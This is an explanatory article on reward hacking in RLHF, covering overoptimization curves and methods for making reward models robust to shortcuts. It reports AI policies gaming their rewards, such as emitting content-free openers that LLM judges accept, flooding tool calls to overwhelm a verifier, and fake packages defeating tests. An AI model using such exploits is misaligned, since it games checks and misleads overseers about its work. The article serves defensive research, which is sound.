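# Defending a reward signal against shortcuts nobody has identified yet

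## How a policy finds weaknesses in its reward that nobody knew about

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it does much to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. For some tasks, a rule can compute the score, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. Many other tasks, such as writing a good summary or a clear explanation, have no such rule, so developers train a second model to do the scoring or ask an existing language model to judge the outputs.

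A learned scorer makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior it finds that raises the score, including behavior that exploits those mistakes. The score can then keep rising while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. Developers can correct the mistakes they know about, but it is harder to deal with those they discover only because training has already exploited them.

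### How people's choices become a score

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The *reference policy* is the same model before this round of training, and it is the baseline for measuring how far training has moved the policy.

To train a *reward model*, developers draw two responses to a prompt from the reference policy and ask a person which is better. They can't do this for every response during training, because training samples massive numbers of responses and human ratings cost too much to collect in real time (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So they fit the reward model to a limited set of human choices and use it to score all other responses.

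The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $R(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

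A gap of zero means an even chance. A gap of one means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of two about 88%. The reward model $R_\theta$ is typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

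where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones.

This procedure does not record why a person preferred a response. Many reward functions explain the same choices, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. If the better answers in the data also tended to be longer, a reward model that scores answers by word count will agree with people fairly often.

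The *true reward* is the quality people want. The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, here the reward model's output, which only approximates the true reward. A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, is a feature of responses that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. For example, padding an answer is a shortcut if the reward model scores longer answers higher regardless of their quality.

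### Training the policy against the score

With a proxy reward $\tilde R$ in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average, over responses the policy produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, adds such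 a penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

The objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the proxy reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores a point above another, its relative odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. Being rare under the reference policy therefore does little to keep a bad response out. Suppose the reference policy gives some worthless reply once in 100,000 draws, the reply's proxy reward is 1, and honest answers average 0.5. A policy that always gives the worthless reply has a KL divergence of $\ln(100{,}000)$, or about 11.5. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.115, which leaves a net score of 0.885, still well above the 0.5 for honest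 answers.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward through shortcuts while the true reward stalls or falls. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) follows a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. A run that gains a little true reward and then loses half of that gain would not count as reward hacking under this definition, although its developers would want to know about the loss.

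### Why training changes what the reward model must get right

Developers test a reward model on an *audit distribution*, a fixed set of prompts and responses, but the policy earns its reward on the *policy-induced distribution*, the responses it produces itself. The two may be close at the start of training, but they differ more with every update. Training makes a response rarer if the reward model scores it too low, so that error stops mattering, but more common if the model scores it too high. Developers who find that a reward model is right about 95% of an audit set therefore know how often it errs on those responses, but little about how often it will err on responses selected for their high scores.

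Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited data would not fix this. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training it on unlimited human choices between the reference policy's responses produces the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

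They also tested the diagnosis. Partway through training, they refitted the reward model on the same human-style labels, giving more weight to pairs that resembled the current policy's output. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% under ordinary training to 73.6%. Part of that gain came from another change in the method, which measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with only the KL change, and 71.7% with the full method. The stale reward model was therefore part of the problem, but perhaps the smaller part in that experiment.

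Correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward doesn't prevent this either. Liu and colleagues point out that a proxy can track the true reward well on everything the reference policy does, yet diverge from it without limit on behaviour that policy never shows.

### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this process. The researchers needed a true reward that they could query cheaply, so they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This *gold reward model* was stronger than the reward models being tested, and its scores were not used to train the policy. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

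The researchers then optimized policies against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Under both methods the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose for a while and then fell.

Simple formulas fit the gold curves. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted to each setting, the gain in gold reward was

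$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and declines more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it predicted the results at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks and slower declines, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

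Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward, as opposed to a mere levelling off, mainly to responses drifting outside the reward model's training distribution, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. They offer this as the most likely explanation and did not isolate it by experiment. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy wastes some effort on noise, but every extra point of proxy reward still brings a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward, so the gold reward would rise more slowly but never fall.

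They found that a stronger KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have, but did not increase the gold reward at a given KL distance from the starting policy. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape of curve in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to measure how much extra data helps. The peak gold reward grew only as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over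 the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by about 40%. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but on either fit more data of the same kind raises the peak slowly. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealized version of KL-penalized training, not actual training runs.

These curves all describe averages, so they predict roughly when a policy will begin to lose true reward, but not which shortcut it will have found.

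### A run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut of this sort that researchers at Tencent AI Lab and several universities found by accident. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions with known answers. The judge that scored its responses was a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rather than a reward model fitted to pairwise choices. It was given the question, the policy's response and a correct reference answer, and it output only whether the response matched the reference. The reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

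The judge's input includes the right answer, which makes the task look easy to score. During the run, however, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. When the researchers ran the finished policy on 5,000 fresh questions, it no longer answered any of them. It produced stock phrases like those that open a worked solution, then stopped. A single phrase made up 94% of its output. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

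The reward alone would not have revealed the problem, because a judge could also accept nine in ten answers from a good policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out more generally that rising rewards can hide a growing share of hacks, and that the record of prompts, responses and verdicts cannot by itself establish which accepted responses are correct. Zhao and colleagues had an unusually visible symptom, the length of the responses. Detecting a shortcut that didn't affect length would have required some other sign, or a person reading the output.

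They then measured how widespread the flaw was. They wrote ten content-free responses. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic openers, three of them not in English. They submitted each as the answer to every question in five benchmarks, from school arithmetic to general reasoning. Any yes from a judge was a false positive. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of ordinary judging ability.

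| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (judge in the collapsed run) | 66.8% | 90.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 80.2% |
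| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 85.3% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 88.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86.8% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 84.4% |

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be fooled. The two Qwen2.5 judges scored within two points of each other on VerifyBench-Hard, but one accepted empty responses five times as often as the other. Averages across responses also mislead, because a policy in training needs only one response that the judge accepts. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses but accepted one of them 87% of the time on one benchmark.

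Common ways of making a judge more careful did not reliably reduce false positives. When judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the larger judge, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut its rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The arithmetic result fits the researchers' conjecture that large judges may solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response.

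### What the repair fixed

To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing judge training set of 160,000 graded responses. They drew 20,000 questions from it, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. Such sentences usually restate the task without solving any of it. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples to produce the repaired judges in the table.

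None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples, so the low rates reflect some generalization. Judges trained on English opening sentences also rejected punctuation marks and openers in other languages. The added training did not make ordinary judging worse. The smaller repaired judge agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for both (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

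The added examples account for less of the improvement than the headline comparison suggests. Multi-sub RM, the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the original 160,000 examples without the additions, had already come down to an average of 1.1%. Adding the 20,000 negatives lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. The lower worst case is still a real improvement, because training pushes a policy toward the worst case.

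It is unclear how far the generalization reaches, because the held-out phrases were new strings of a familiar kind, responses with no content. Zhao and colleagues note that similar cues could appear at the end of a solution, in phrases that signal checking or second thoughts, and they leave those to future work. They also searched 1.5 million short text entries for phrases similar to their English openers and found new ones that GPT-4o accepted up to half the time on school arithmetic. They don't report those rates for the repaired judges. Their evidence for the repair comes from fixed test responses, and they did not do a new training run against a repaired judge.

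### Does repairing one shortcut protect against the next?

The answer depends on what people already have in hand when they make the repair, and here three situations differ.

A **known shortcut** is one that somebody has named and can measure, such as length. Developers can build training pairs that vary it, subtract its effect from the score, or test for it directly. The empty responses became a known shortcut once Zhao and colleagues read their policy's output.

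An **unknown shortcut visible in existing data** is one that nobody has identified yet, although responses that show it already appear in the preference data or in samples from the reference policy. A search can find it before training begins. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, reports an audit that used 16 sampled programs per coding task to predict where leaky tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the predicted false positives.

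Until training has moved the policy, a **shortcut that appears only under optimization** is either absent from the data or too rare for any reasonable sample to contain it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes one that emerged when its LLM-based verifier was used as a reward. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the verifier and led to false passes. Nobody would have thought to put such strings in an audit set beforehand. The Gaia2 team added a style check, and the exploit stopped in follow-up runs.

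The boundary between the last two depends partly on how many responses are drawn. If the reference policy gives a certain response once in 100,000 draws, an audit of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it. The collapsed run's settings, 30,000 questions with four responses each, allow for 120,000 draws. That gives about a 70% chance of producing the response at least once, even if the policy never changed. One such draw may not be enough to start a collapse, but each time the response is rewarded, the policy becomes more likely to produce it again.

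*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that a pattern can become more common during training only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The paper cites a small verifier that failed fixed probes at high rates but that policies did not exploit during training, although they did exploit a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from it. Measuring how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge rewarded it, before training began, predicted which loophole a policy would exploit first. This measurement requires a list of candidate patterns, so it ranks only shortcuts that people have already thought to look for.

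Repairing the judge blocks one exploit, but the policy remains under the same pressure to raise its score. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal and found one task that was open to independent attacks through fake packages, fake processes and fake binaries, so blocking one attack left the others available. Zhao and colleagues' tests on held-out phrases cannot rule out similar remaining weaknesses in their judges, since Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on fixed data can miss such failures. The relevant test is to train a fresh policy against the repaired judge and examine what it produces.

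## Training the reward model to ignore features that do not matter

Zhao and colleagues could repair their judges only after a policy had exposed the flaw. A more ambitious approach is to train the reward model not to learn shortcuts, including those nobody has listed. Many attempts assume that a feature which truly makes a response better predicts people's choices equally well wherever those choices come from, while how well a shortcut predicts them varies with the source.

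### A link that holds in every setting

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the assumption with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The strength of the link between cows and grass then differs by country, which is a reason to distrust it, but this difference is visible only if the two sets of pictures are kept separate.

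A *setting* is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one country's photographs. (Most papers call it an environment.) In preference data, the settings might be groups of annotators, prompt topics, or the models that wrote the responses. Invariant Risk Minimization, or IRM, looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a predictor $w$ that works from it, such that $w$ is the best possible predictor in every setting at once:

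$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}\mathcal{L}_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\,\mathcal{L}_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every setting } e.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the prediction error in setting $e$. A representation that includes the landscape fails the constraint, because the best way to use the landscape for prediction differs between the two countries.

Checking the constraint directly would mean finding a separate best predictor for each setting at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix $w$ at the number 1 and measure how much the error in each setting would change if $w$ moved slightly:

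$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[\mathcal{L}_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,\mathcal{L}_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much predictive accuracy the method will give up for stability.

For a reward model, $\Phi$ is the score itself and $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons from setting $e$. The penalty measures whether stretching or shrinking all the score gaps would fit that setting's choices better. Suppose one group of annotators picks the longer answer 80% of the time and another does so 90% of the time. If a reward model scores answers only by which is longer, the best gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, for the first group and $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, for the second. No single gap is best for both, so the penalty is above zero unless the model ignores length. If both groups pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time, a gap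 of 1.10 is best for both, and a reward model that scores only accuracy, using that gap, has zero penalty.

Neither training on all the data at once nor training for the setting where the model does worst has this effect. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case in which one variable causes the target and another is only an after-effect of the target. Ordinary regression puts a weight of 0.91 on the after-effect in one training setting and 0.95 in the other, even though the link between the after-effect and the target could disappear in a new setting. They prove that, under standard regularity conditions, training for the worst setting leads to a stationary point of some weighted average of the settings' errors, so a model trained this way also relies on the after-effect.

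### How IRM performs on text

Early tests of IRM on text were discouraging. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) recounts that IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts in data. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the settings were ordinary genres of text, but it did better when researchers built the settings so that a known bias was more common in one than in another.

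Grunenwald and colleagues then ran their own tests under conditions that favour IRM. They planted a shortcut in three text-classification tasks in three different ways, giving nine combinations. In most of these, the shortcut matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other. In the test data it was systematically misleading. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in sorting film plots by genre, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. When the shortcut was equally strong in both settings, there was no difference for IRM to use, and it reduced to ordinary training.

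Penalizing a shortcut can reduce overall accuracy more when the shortcut has meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman's usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's usually in negative ones. A strong penalty cut the accuracy lost to a misleading name from 18.6 points to 4.9, though this slightly overstates the improvement because opposite errors on positive and negative reviews partly cancel. Overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%.

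These experiments trained only one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Developers usually train the whole reward model, and IRM has a weak record with large networks. A network that can fit every training example has almost no error left in any setting, so the penalty has little effect even if the network uses the shortcut. The researchers also knew the shortcut and arranged the settings so that its strength varied. IRM does not require anyone to label the shortcut, but somebody must divide the data in a way that exposes it.

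### Two explanations of the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, no method can work out the settings from the responses and choices alone.

Their counterexample uses two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, but it is easier to follow as preference data. The version here has 10,000 comparisons. In each, one answer is more accurate and one is longer, and sometimes these are the same answer. Two annotator groups each made half of the comparisons, but the dataset does not record which group made which. The first column of numbers shows everything the dataset contains, and the others show two ways it could have arisen.

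| The answer people chose was | All comparisons | Story A, group 1 | Story A, group 2 | Story B, group 1 | Story B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate and longer | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| more accurate but shorter | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| longer but less accurate | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| shorter and less accurate | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |

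Stories A and B produce the same totals: the more accurate answer wins 75% of the time, and the longer answer wins 85% of the time. In story A, people want accuracy. Both groups choose the more accurate answer 75% of the time, while the longer answer wins 80% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. In story B, people want length. Both groups choose the longer answer 85% of the time, while the more accurate answer wins 80% of the time in one group and 70% in the other.

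A method that has only the totals can't tell which story is true. Ordinary training would rely on length, because the longer answer wins 85% of all comparisons and the more accurate one only 75%, which would be correct in story B but not in story A. If story B seems far-fetched, it is only because the words "accuracy" and "length" remind us what people ought to want. The choices themselves don't contain that knowledge. If the dataset recorded each comparison's group, IRM could distinguish the stories by checking which percentage stayed constant across groups.

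Theorem 1 in Lin and colleagues' paper makes the point general. Let $X_v$ be the features that truly determine the label $Y$ and $X_s$ the shortcuts, and suppose that the shortcuts occur together with the label in the pooled data (formally, $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$). Then there is always another division of the features, into $X_v'$ and $X_s'$, with two properties:

- $X_v'$ differs from $X_v$ and includes at least one of the shortcuts.
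- $X_v'$ and $X_s'$, together with suitable noise, generate exactly the same joint distribution $P(X,Y)$.

The two explanations agree on the entire distribution, which is why more data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the usual version, the digit's shape determines the label and its colour is the shortcut. They built a second version in which colour determines the label and shape is the shortcut. In both, the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of the test images.

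| Method | Given the settings? | Test accuracy, shape is the true feature | Test accuracy, colour is the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model, uses it to split the data into guessed settings, and then learns features that are stable across them. This works if the ordinary model relies on the shortcut. When colour was the shortcut, the ordinary model relied on it, and EIIL scored 67.2%. When colour was the true feature, the ordinary model still relied on it, so EIIL treated colour as a shortcut and scored 17.8%. EIIL's training accuracy was similar in both versions (72.5% and 74.0%), so it did not reveal the failure.

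### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues also work out what would restore identification. Suppose that each example comes with some additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place of collection, and that the method can use any function $\rho(Z)$ to divide the data into settings. Write $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed variables are known. Then $Z$ must meet two conditions:

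$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\ \text{ for every }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ \ge\ C>0\ \text{ for every shortcut } X_s^k \text{ and some }\rho.$$

The first condition means that $Z$ adds no information about the label once the true features are known. If it fails, the method throws away a true feature. The second means that, for every shortcut, some division of the data changes how well the shortcut predicts the label. If it fails for one shortcut, the method keeps that shortcut. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are together sufficient, and each necessary, for the method to separate true features from shortcuts. EIIL violates the first condition because it splits the data by a function of the inputs and labels themselves.

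The variable $Z$ does not have to be the shortcut itself. In one experiment, the task was to tell from photographs whether people were smiling, and the shortcut was their gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6% on the worst test group. Using one annotation other than gender as $Z$ left that score unchanged, but using four raised it to 63.5%, and using seven, including age and eyeglasses, raised it to 67.3%. IRM, which received the gender annotation, reached 75.0%.

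These conditions help in choosing settings for preference data. Prompt topic is risky because a good proof and a good poem have different qualities, so the true features would look unstable too. Annotator groups carry the same risk if experts and lay readers value different things. The identity of the model that wrote each response looks safer. Models differ in their verbal habits, and if annotators do not know which model wrote a response, its identity should affect their choices only through the text.

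There is some evidence that these habits matter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines policies trained directly on preference pairs that all came from the same two models. The policies got better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones without a corresponding improvement in quality. The paper attributes this to systematic signals beyond the intended preference. A dataset that mixed many pairs of models and recorded which model wrote each response might show those signals varying.

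Some settings also have more reliable labels than others. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, train policies to behave consistently across different wordings of the same request. Some wordings allow automatic checking, while others depend on a learned judge. Enforcing consistency by penalizing the variance of the errors can make the policy worse where the feedback is reliable. With two settings whose errors are $E_1$ and $E_2$, the gradient of that penalty is proportional to $(E_1-E_2)(\nabla E_1-\nabla E_2)$, so it pushes the lower error up as well as the higher one down. Their method instead treats the reliable setting's error as a fixed target and penalizes only the others for differing from it. A variance penalty could cause the same problem in a reward model trained on labels from both careful and careless annotators.

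### Generating pairs that change or preserve quality

When a preference dataset comes without useful settings, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gets the missing information from a language model. Its method, CROME, prompts Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Gemini then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs, with the better version marked as preferred.

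A further set of pairs teaches the reward model what to ignore. CROME takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie. With $\Delta$ as the gap between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta=0$. The two answers may differ in length, formatting and many other ways, and the loss discourages the reward model from scoring any of those differences, although nobody has listed them. CROME keeps only the generated pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

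Other methods of this type do need a list of shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalizes correlations between the reward and a chosen set of shortcuts, such as length and tone. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes ties by applying a known transformation that changes a shortcut but leaves quality roughly unchanged.

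Moya and colleagues also show that, in a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of features, training on a tie changes only the weights of features that differ between the two responses. It has no effect if the model already scores the responses equally. Training on a tie therefore cannot make a model ignore a feature that neither response has.

Srivastava and colleagues support their method with a theorem about an idealized version. It assumes that all attributes are yes-or-no, that the true reward depends only on the quality attributes and pairs of them, and that each generated answer changes exactly one quality attribute and no shortcuts. The error in the learned weights then grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts, so there can be very many of them. Real rewrites can break the assumption that shortcuts stay fixed, since a clearer or more complete answer is often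 longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the irrelevant-question ties as a remedy, but the theorem covers only the pairs of answers that differ in quality.

The CROME experiments used reward models built on three base models and mainly compared CROME with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. In the version built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, CROME ranked 87.8% of pairs correctly on the public test RewardBench, against 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Its largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, where it scored 87.1% against 74.7%. But in the Bradley–Terry version, CROME scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions, 65.8% against 69.2%.

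The more relevant test for unnamed shortcuts is reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME did better than its rivals on 21 of them without having trained on any. When a smaller language model, Gemma-3-27B, named the attributes and wrote the pairs, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, and it did better on 18 of the 23 changes.

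### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, add no new data. Their reward model, CausalRM, divides its internal summary of a response into two parts: $z^c$, which should hold quality, and $z^{nc}$, which should hold everything else. Only $z^c$ feeds the reward. The network trains to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\mathrm{KL}}-\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

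The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding the original summary from the two parts together, which discourages the network from discarding information. The last term involves an adversary, a second predictor that is trained to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$. The rest of the network is trained to increase the adversary's error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, which should remove any information that predicts choices from $z^{nc}$.

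This method can fail because a shortcut in the training data also predicts choices. If longer answers tend to win, the adversary can use length, so training against it pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, even though length belongs there, and perhaps into $z^c$. The limit on $z^c$ may remove a shortcut that adds little to what quality already predicts, but a shortcut that adds a lot should survive. Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to CausalRM because CausalRM uses only responses and choices. Whether it separates the features correctly depends on whether its architecture happens to favour the right ones.

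The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen training responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then added it to test responses regardless of which was better. Compared with training on clean data, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4, and InfoRM, which limits information in a similar way but has no second part, lost 4.0. CausalRM's scores on maths problems also varied little with solution length. Nothing in the training objective explains why such a predictive phrase stayed out of the reward. The digit experiments are a reason for caution, because EIIL looked equally successful until the two features swapped roles.

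Yang and colleagues also trained policies against these reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On maths problems, the true reward is easy to check because the final answer is either right or wrong. The table shows results on problems from the same sources as the training data. GoalRM is a competing method that trains the representation to separate good responses from bad ones.

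| Reward model | Ranks the better solution first | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM ranked solutions almost as well as the ordinary reward model, yet the policy trained on it lost 19 points. Predicted reward and actual correctness diverged sharply during that run, but moved together throughout the CausalRM run. GoalRM, which does not separate quality from everything else, achieved most of CausalRM's advantage over ordinary training, so the separation may account for only a small part of the gain.

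### Relying on what labellers have in common

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) model a response as the result of hidden factors, some related to quality and some to shortcuts. They set out conditions under which a method provably separates the two kinds.

Their first theorem applies when someone can measure a stand-in for the shortcut, such as length. If the shortcut-related factors vary enough with that measurement, a method can recover all the remaining factors with none of the shortcut mixed in. The theorem defines the remaining factors as those statistically independent of the stand-in, so if good answers to some questions have to be long, the method discards the part of quality that correlates with length.

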